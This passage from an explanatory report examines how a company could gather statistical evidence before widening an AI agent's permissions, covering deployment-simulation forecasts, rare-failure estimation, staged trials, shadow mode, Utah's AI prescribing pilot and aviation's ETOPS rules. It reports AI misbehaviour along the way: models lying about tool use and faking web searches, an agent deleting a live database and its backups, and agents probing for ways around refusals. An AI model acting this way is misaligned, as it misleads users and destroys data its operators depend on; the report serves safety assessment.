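4. Fix a set of instructions for grading each known kind, and use another model to count how often each occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare the rates.

The detector labelled 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, so by this measure they were very similar to real ones. The researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, made-up facts and false claims about tools. They made equivalent forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models' rates were known. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a fairer test.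 The researchers revised their method after the model's release, but they fixed the new forecasts before looking at the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale between forecast and actual rates over the 60 combinations of category and model. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is a small error for behaviours that may occur only a few times in 100,000 responses.

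The correlation is weaker evidence that the method can predict change. Some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that roughly preserves their order will have a high correlation. The published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the old model's rates. On the scoring rule the researchers chose in advance, the simulation beat the old rates in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall.

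| Incidents per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best for lying about tools, where it predicted a threefold increase that no one could have inferred from the old rate. The largest miss was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It predicted that the problem would nearly disappear, but the rate tripled.

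The method does better when rates change a lot. In 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old rate did. It also predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content across the three releases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused problems before. Developers most need to know about large changes, although nobody can tell before a release which categories will have them.

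### Environment errors and changes in use

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product or because people use the new model differently. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. If the simulation were perfect, this would reproduce the real rates apart from chance. Written as ratios, the errors are

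> environment error = rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations / its rate in real use
>
> usage error = rate when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations / rate when it replays its own
>
> total error = environment error × usage error

The errors can partly cancel. If the simulation halves the estimated rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times the true rate. It is then off by 25%, although either error alone would put it off by 50%.

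For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers find this encouraging because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what users will do. They suspect the main cause was a difference between how the simulation and the real product generated responses, and they have since fixed it.

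But the small usage errors come from successive versions of a chatbot that people used for much the same things. The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. The forecasts also covered only one response at a time and left out coding agents and business customers.

This limits how much the method can help in deciding permissions. The ticket company could replay its six months of sessions with a new model and learn a lot about how that model would behave on the test copy. Replaying them with the old model would mostly reproduce the old record. But none of the sessions includes a request to change a live order, because the agent could never change one. To learn how either model would behave on the live database, the company would have to write new situations, which brings back the problem of choosing a realistic mix.

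Agents are also harder to simulate than chatbots because their next step depends on what their tools return. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used a coding agent. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services.

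A judge model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. Without the extra information, it mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this environment, it misbehaved at rates close to the real ones. The paper also forecasts rates for GPT-5.5 but does not compare them with rates measured after that model's release.

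The original session is less useful when the new model takes a different path from the old one, which is also when its behaviour is most likely to be new. If a simulator has been given only responses from a test database, its output for a live database would be a guess when the command is one that nobody has run there.

### Finding and forecasting rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic simulation will miss failures too rare for its sample. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial testing for rare dangers.

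Testers can improve their chances of seeing failures by sampling risky situations more often than they arise, then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for the oversampling. Suppose that 0.1% of an agent's sessions are risky and that it fails in 1% of those. A random sample of 10,000 sessions would contain about 10 risky ones, and there would be about a 90% chance that the agent failed in none of them. If the testers instead choose 5,000 risky sessions and 5,000 ordinary ones, they can expect about 50 failures.

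The raw failure rate in this sample would be 0.5%, which is far too high because half of the sessions are risky. Direct standardisation on the mix in real use corrects this:

> estimated failure rate = 0.001 × (50 / 5,000) + 0.999 × (0 / 5,000) = 0.00001

The estimate is 1 failure in 100,000 sessions. If a wider permission raised the share of risky sessions to 10%, and the agent's failure rate in those sessions did not change, the same test results would give an estimate of 1 in 1,000.

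Oversampling works well for known dangers but much less well for unexpected ones, because it depends on the testers knowing which sessions are risky. They saw no failures in 5,000 ordinary sessions, but that only rules out failure rates above about 0.06% in those sessions, which is 60 times the overall estimate. If the agent sometimes fails in sessions that look harmless, those failures could outnumber all the others, and the test would probably not find them.

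Researchers are also trying to forecast failures too rare to appear in any test. A model's response to the same prompt varies, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once might get a harmful one 1 time in 10,000. Erik Jones and colleagues, in *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* (2025), estimate this probability for each prompt in a test and study how the highest values grow as they add more prompts. In an invented example, the most dangerous prompt out of 100 produces a harmful response 1 time in 100,000, the most dangerous out of 1,000 does so 1 time in 10,000, and the most dangerous out of 10,000 does so 1 time in 1,000. If the trend continued, the most dangerous out of a million would do so 1 time in 10.

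Jones and colleagues found that such trends could predict behaviour for up to about a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. That would let a developer learn something about a month of use from a test of ordinary size. The extrapolation assumes that the later prompts are the same kind as the earlier ones.

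## What evidence would justify wider permissions

A company that wants to widen an agent's permissions usually has some evidence from the old setting, such as six months of incident-free sessions, and wants it to count in the new one. People tend to either reuse an old record in full or discard it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked out how much of such a record an assessor can keep.

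### Carrying old evidence to a new setting

Their example is a self-driving car that has driven around a city through autumn and winter without a failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the streets stay the same, and only the weather, light and traffic change. The paper divides driving into scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road, and asks how confident an assessor can be that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. The assessor starts with three beliefs:

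- There is an 80% chance that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 winter scenarios.
- There is an 80% chance that it does equally well in summer.
- There is a 90% chance that its summer failure rate is no higher than its winter one.

The third belief comes from comparing the seasons. In the example, 14% of winter scenarios are hazardous, compared with 9% in summer.

Many different sets of detailed opinions fit these three beliefs. Conservative Bayesian inference searches all of them for the set that gives the lowest confidence after the evidence comes in. For 1,000 clean winter scenarios, the worst case is approximately this:

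| How often the car fails | Chance beforehand | Chance of 1,000 clean winter scenarios | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 in both seasons | 70% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| Never in winter, just over 1 in 1,000 in summer | 10% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 in both seasons | 10% | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| Always in winter, 1 in 10,000 in summer | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The assessor's confidence in the car's summer safety is now 63.3 / (63.3 + 10.0 + 3.7), or 82%, up from 80%. A thousand clean summer scenarios would have raised it to 91%. The difference comes from the second row, a car that is perfect in winter and poor in summer. That car would always produce a clean winter record, so a clean winter record can't count against that possibility.

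Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that 1,000 clean scenarios in the old setting replace about 120 in the new one. A direct calculation from the table gives about 160. With either figure, the old record provides some evidence about the new setting, but much less than the number of scenarios suggests.

The exchange rate also depends on the 90% belief that the new setting is no worse. If that belief drops to 80%, the remaining 20% doubt could cover every case in which the car is unsafe in summer, and no number of incident-free winters can reduce that doubt. Zhao and colleagues found a similar effect for a self-driving car moved to a second city. In their example, 69 million miles without a death are enough to show that the car is at least as safe as human drivers in the first city. An assessor who is certain that the second city is no more dangerous needs no new miles there. One who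 is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

An extremely long clean record in the first city can even lower an assessor's confidence that the car is safe in the second. As clean miles accumulate, the assessor becomes more inclined to think the car is nearly perfect in the first city, so any difference in its safety in the second is more likely to be for the worse.

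Wider permissions usually make an agent's new setting more dangerous than its old one. In the running example, the agent went from 100 dangerous opportunities with safeguards to 1,000 with none. Its behaviour may change too, as Llama's did when it got tools in the simulated bank. A manager therefore can't start out 90% confident that the failure rate will be no higher, and the exchange rate of 1,000 for 120 doesn't apply. Companies also often change an agent's model at about the time they change its permissions, whereas the car in the example stays the same.

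### Starting small

If the old record says little about the new permission, most of the early risk comes from the chance that the company has misjudged the agent. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put this in a simple formula:

> highest expected failure rate = (chance the safety claim is right) × (claimed rate) + (chance it is wrong) × (worst rate if it is wrong)

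Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but think it could fail once in 1,000 if they are wrong. They should plan for a failure rate of up to about 1 in 100,000 (0.01 × 0.001), which is ten thousand times the claimed rate. Claiming an even lower rate would hardly help, because nearly all of the risk comes from the 1% chance that they are wrong. Likewise, a manager who is 90% sure that an agent attempts something harmful in at most 1 in 100,000 dangerous opportunities, but thinks the rate could otherwise be 1 in 100, should plan for about 1 in 1,000.

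Operation without accidents reduces this risk slowly. In another of the paper's examples, an assessor who is 80% sure the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 still has to see 1,000 accident-free uses before accepting even 1 in 10,000 as an upper limit on the expected rate.

This is a good reason to start with a small release and expand it as evidence arrives. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes this as common practice for new types of self-driving vehicle. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) call it confidence bootstrapping and calculate how large each expansion can be.

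They begin with P, the assessor's initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. If it has faults, nobody knows how often it will fail, so the method assumes whichever failure rate makes the forecast worst. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the clean period so far. The chance that the system then gets through a further period k times as long is at least

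> the smallest value, for any x from 0 to 1, of (P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the smallest value is 0.94, when x is about 0.7. The most worrying fault is therefore a moderate one, rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to appear in the next period. The paper gives the initial confidence needed for different steps:

| Length of the next period, compared with the clean one | Initial confidence needed for a 90% chance of no mishap | For a 95% chance |
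|---|---|---|
| One fifth as long | 26% | 50% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% |
| 3 times as long | 80% | 90% |
| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% |

The further ahead an assessor wants to predict an agent's safety, the more of their confidence must come from sources other than its incident-free record. But predicting a short period at a time requires only modest initial confidence, and each period adds evidence for the next.

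In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a developer accepts a 10% chance of a mishap during testing and has enough initial confidence for k = 3. One test car runs for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine. Those 13 car-months without a mishap support another 39, which will last nine cars a little over four months.

A larger fleet uses up the same allowance faster. This is a serious problem with software agents because a company can start a thousand more copies in an afternoon. Suppose the ticket company's agent has handled 300 dangerous opportunities on the live database without a harmful attempt, and k is 3, so the evidence covers another 900. At 10 opportunities a day, that allowance would last three months. If the company gave every team the agent and the number rose to 300 a day, it would last three days.

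An agent built on a language model almost certainly has some faults, so P needs a looser meaning. Bishop and colleagues show that the method still works approximately if P is the confidence that failures are too rare to matter over the forecast period. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would hardly affect a forecast for 900 opportunities, but it would affect one for 100,000. In the method's basic form, a single mishap also reduces confidence to zero. They think this is reasonable early on, when a mishap would be a strong warning, but it makes the method unsuitable for long operation, in which even a good system will eventually fail.

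The method also requires future use to resemble past use. It can justify moving from 10 live database tasks a day to 30, then to 90, but it can't justify the first live task from an incident-free record on a test copy. Each new permission needs its own record, starting with a small number of tasks.

### A trial for one permission

The ticket company could decide by running a trial of one specific permission. For example, the agent could be allowed to correct a customer's name, seat or delivery address without approval, but not to delete orders or change the structure of the database. This is a more useful definition than "access to the live database", which is too vague.

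It then has to decide how much harm it would tolerate. Suppose it expects 200 dangerous opportunities a year under this permission, has safeguards that stop half of harmful attempts, and would accept one serious error every ten years. The highest acceptable rate of harmful attempts is then

> 0.1 harms a year / (200 opportunities × 0.5) = 0.001

or 1 in 1,000. By the rule of three, a 95% upper bound at that level needs about 3,000 dangerous opportunities with no harmful attempt, including attempts that a safeguard blocked.

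Graders have to check what the agent tried to do in every opportunity. If they catch only 80% of harmful attempts, the company needs about 3,750 opportunities. If they review only a random tenth, it needs about 30,000. The opportunities also have to be varied, since *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* found that even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can undo much of the confidence gained from a run without failures.

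A trial that requires zero harmful attempts in 3,000 opportunities can fail an agent that meets the safety standard. An agent that makes a harmful attempt in only 1 in 10,000 opportunities, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still have about a 26% chance of failing. The company could instead plan a longer trial that allows for a few harmful attempts.

| Harmful attempts allowed | Dangerous opportunities needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
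|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

If the trial allows one harmful attempt, the good agent's chance of failing falls to about 8%. But the company must choose its row before the trial starts, because if it plans for zero harmful attempts and moves to the next row each time the agent makes one, a bad agent gets several chances to pass.

The company can first run the agent in **shadow mode**, where it proposes changes to real customer orders but doesn't carry them out. Staff do the work as usual, and graders compare the agent's proposals with what should have been done. Unlike deployment simulation, shadow mode can include real requests that the agent could only carry out with the new permission. It can't damage an order as long as the agent has no credentials for writing to the database.

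Because the agent's proposals aren't carried out, graders have to work out from detailed logs what would have happened. Salako and Muhammad mention a US trial of vehicle warning systems that recorded data ten times a second alongside video, so that analysts could identify valid, false and missed alerts. The ticket company would similarly need a copy of each order as it was when the agent proposed its change.

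Shadow mode works best for short tasks. In a long task, the agent's second step depends on the result of its first, but the first step was never carried out. If the company feeds in the results of the employee's actions instead, the agent follows the employee's path and may never reach the point where it would make its worst mistake. Running the agent's commands on a fresh copy of the database helps, although the copy may lack links to the payment system or the email server.

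At 200 dangerous opportunities a year, the company would also need 15 years to collect 3,000 this way. Testers would have to stage most of them, and the company could use shadow mode to check whether the staged cases resemble real ones. A clean year in shadow mode would only put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, but it could reveal kinds of request the testers hadn't thought of.

When the agent starts making real changes, the company should choose at random which eligible tasks the agent can do without approval, and keep requiring approval for the rest. This removes confounding by indication, because nobody's judgement about a task affects whether the agent works on it unsupervised. It also satisfies positivity within the eligible group, meaning that every eligible task has some chance of being done with approval and some chance of being done without it. A small share, such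 as 5% of tasks, is enough to begin with. If one task can affect the next, the company should randomize whole days or teams instead of individual tasks.

A small company is unlikely to learn from the comparison whether the permission makes rare harm more likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in harmful attempts from 1 to 2 per 1,000 opportunities, it would need about 23,500 opportunities in each group. It can detect more common problems much sooner. About 430 tasks in each group would be enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of changes that staff later have to correct. The comparison would also show how much time the permission saves, which the company should know before it accepts any extra risk.

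During the trial, safeguards that don't depend on the agent's good behaviour have to limit the harm. The company could restrict each command to one order, keep the previous version of every record for 30 days, and hold outgoing emails for an hour. If a bad change costs at most $500 to fix and the system pauses the agent after every 20 changes until someone has checked them, a run of bad changes costs at most $10,000. PocketOS had no such limit, and its agent could delete the live database and the backups with one command.

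The company should decide in advance what will end the trial and what happens then. It might withdraw the permission after any harmful change that gets past the safeguards, or after more blocked attempts than its plan allows. Software should withdraw the permission automatically, because a manager who has promised customers faster service may otherwise dismiss the first failure as a fluke.

Auto mode's limit on blocked actions is already a simple rule of this kind. If a session reaches the limit and nobody is there to take over, Anthropic's software ends the session. This guards against an agent that keeps looking for a way around a refusal. One harmful action in each of a hundred separate sessions wouldn't trigger it, so the company also needs a rule for the whole trial.

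In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) propose a method that raises confidence gradually while software stays within its limits but cuts it immediately when the software breaks one. They studied software that detects traffic cones at construction sites. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a success rate of 95.7%. If an assessor simply added new results to those totals, ten misses in a row would lower the rate only to 95.3%. They acknowledge that their method departs from ordinary Bayesian updating, but this seems a sensible trade-off for deciding when to pause an agent, since a sudden run of failures may mean that conditions have changed and the old totals no longer apply.

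Restarting a failed trial can defeat the purpose of a stopping rule. Suppose a company requires 300 consecutive opportunities without a harmful attempt, and its agent makes one in 1 of every 100. In a single trial, the agent has about a 5% chance of passing. If the company restarts the count after every failure and continues for up to 3,000 opportunities in total, the agent has about an 80% chance of passing at some point. Adjusting the agent's instructions before each restart makes the process look more credible, but doesn't change these odds if the adjustments don't work.

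A new model needs a new trial, but the company can reuse the staged cases, grading rules and limits, so the trial takes much less time than the first. The company should add fresh cases each time, because developers may have tuned the new model on the old ones. Zhao and colleagues apply the same calculation to a new software version as to a second city, so the old model's record helps only to the extent that the company has good grounds for thinking the new model is no worse.

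### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that resembles this design in several ways. It allows an AI system from a company called Nolla Health to prescribe acne treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out the three stages as the company describes them:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
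| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

To move to the next stage, the system has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing.

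The first stage is especially well designed because physicians can refuse bad prescriptions before they reach patients, and each refusal counts as evidence of the system's error rate. If the first 100 prescriptions were all correct, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 3%. If the first 500 were all correct, it would be about 0.6%.

The rules allow weaker results than that. If physicians disagreed with 5 of the first 100 prescriptions, the system would just meet its target, and the upper bound on its disagreement rate would be about 10%. Some disagreements may only reflect a preference between two reasonable creams, so it would help to know how many involved a prescription that could have hurt someone.

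If no serious adverse events occur in the first stage, that is weak evidence about the system, since two physicians checked everything. Only the second stage tests what happens when the system prescribes alone. If the 500 patients include the first 100, the second stage adds about 400, and finding no serious adverse events among them would put the upper bound on their rate at about 0.75%. The third stage would be slow to find rare errors that patients don't notice. If the system makes one such error a month, a 10% sample has only a 10% chance of including it.

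These odds may be acceptable for treating acne but would be poor for chemotherapy. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A bound of 0.6% on errors with those drugs would not justify letting the system prescribe pills, which the contract also rules out. Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts for 12 months and covers only the services in the company's proposal, which the parties can change only in writing. It also prevents the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm, and disclaims any state endorsement of the technology.

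An earlier Utah pilot let another company's AI renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then a sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is a good idea because a good record with blood pressure tablets can't then hide a poor one with antidepressants. If the first 250 renewals in a class contain no errors, the upper bound on that class's error rate is about 1.2%. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter raising concerns about the pilot, signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

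### Longer routes for twin-engine airliners

Aviation has a much older example of a permission that widened with experience. For decades, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at single-engine speed. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines that met special standards, known as ETOPS, and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180. This opened most ocean routes to twin-engine aircraft.

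A central requirement was a low rate of engine shutdowns in flight. For two-hour routes, the standard was about 1 shutdown per 20,000 engine hours across all aircraft of the type, and for three-hour routes it was 1 per 50,000. If one engine fails and the other is equally reliable, the chance that the second also stops before the aircraft lands is

> two-hour route: 2 / 20,000 = 1 in 10,000
>
> three-hour route: 3 / 50,000 = about 1 in 17,000

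The stricter standard therefore more than made up for the longer diversion. It could also be checked. Showing a rate of 1 in 50,000 with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 engine hours without a shutdown, which 20 aircraft flying 4,000 hours a year each would log in about 11 months.

An engine's record predicts its safety on longer routes much better than an agent's clean record predicts its safety under wider permissions. An engine in steady cruise does nearly the same work whether the closest airport is one hour away or three. The longer route makes a shutdown more dangerous without making it much more likely, and the extra danger is easy to calculate. Crews can hardly overlook a shutdown, and airlines have to report it. Most shutdowns end in a safe landing, so the authorities could count hundreds of near misses without waiting for a crash.

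The ticket company's move to the live database changes the agent's work, its safeguards and possibly its behaviour. A closer parallel to ETOPS would be an agent that already runs the same maintenance job every night with an engineer on call. If the company wants to run that job without the engineer, the work stays the same and only the harm from a failure increases. The agent's rate of harmful attempts on the job would then be good evidence, as long as the company had counted the attempts the engineer caught.

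The calculation for the second engine assumes that the two engines fail independently. In 1983 a three-engine Eastern Air Lines jet lost oil from all its engines because mechanics had left the same seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed. ETOPS rules therefore limit when one mechanic can do the same work on both engines. Copies of an AI agent share a model and can all misread an unusual instruction in the same way, so using a second copy to check the first gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

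ETOPS doesn't always require a long service record. The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for three-hour routes in 1995, before it had carried any passengers, based on a long programme of ground and flight tests. Good tests can replace experience when engineers understand how a product fails and can reproduce the conditions. That is much harder for an agent because nobody can list the requests it will receive.

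### Matching the evidence to the damage

A company could reasonably object that all this costs too much. At ten minutes each, grading 3,000 opportunities takes 500 hours of skilled work, and a new model may arrive a few months later. Delay can also harm patients. Nolla presents its system as a way to avoid the waits and fees of visiting a dermatologist, and a patient who goes untreated for three more months doesn't appear in any count of AI incidents. Employees may also bypass the official process if it is too slow, just as many Claude Code users have switched off permission checks.

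Part of the answer is that low-stakes permissions don't need 3,000 opportunities. Suppose a company is willing to lose an average of L dollars per dangerous opportunity through harmful attempts, and a successful attempt costs D dollars. If nothing stops the attempts, it can tolerate a rate of L/D, and by the rule of three it needs

> clean opportunities = 3 × D / L

| Cost of one harmful action | Tolerable rate, if L is $10 | Clean opportunities needed |
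|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 10 | 30 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

An afternoon of testing might be enough for the first row, but almost no company could gather enough evidence for the last. Making an action reversible is often much easier than proving that an agent will never misuse it. For example, if a tested backup reduces the cost of a deleted database from $1 million to $10,000, it also reduces the evidence needed from 300,000 opportunities to 3,000.

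Auto mode similarly leaves edits inside a project unchecked, partly because people can review and undo them with version control. Anthropic describes the classifier's 17% miss rate as a large improvement for people who would otherwise have no checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully approve every action. Anthropic says auto mode should not simply replace careful human review "on high-stakes infrastructure".

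Strong evidence from other sources can also shorten a trial. With the formula that Zhao and colleagues use, an assessor who starts 90% confident that an agent's rate of harmful attempts is at most 1 in 10,000 needs only about 830 opportunities without a harmful attempt to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, compared with about 5,700 for an assessor who starts 10% confident. The initial 90% confidence has to rest on strong evidence, such as a database rule that rejects any command affecting more than one order, which engineers can verify by ordinary methods, and six trouble-free months with the agent on a test copy wouldn't be enough.

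Staged release also reduces the harm from delay, because some people benefit while the evidence accumulates. Utah's first two stages could take as little as 12 weeks, and patients can get treatment from the first day.

The formula for clean opportunities is only a guide, because it treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $1 million as equal to a certain loss of $10. A large company might accept that risk, but the loss could bankrupt a small one. The formula also doesn't work for harms with no sensible dollar value, such as a death or the release of thousands of people's medical records. For actions that could cause such harms, no affordable trial would produce enough evidence, and the company should keep requiring approval from someone who has time to read each request.
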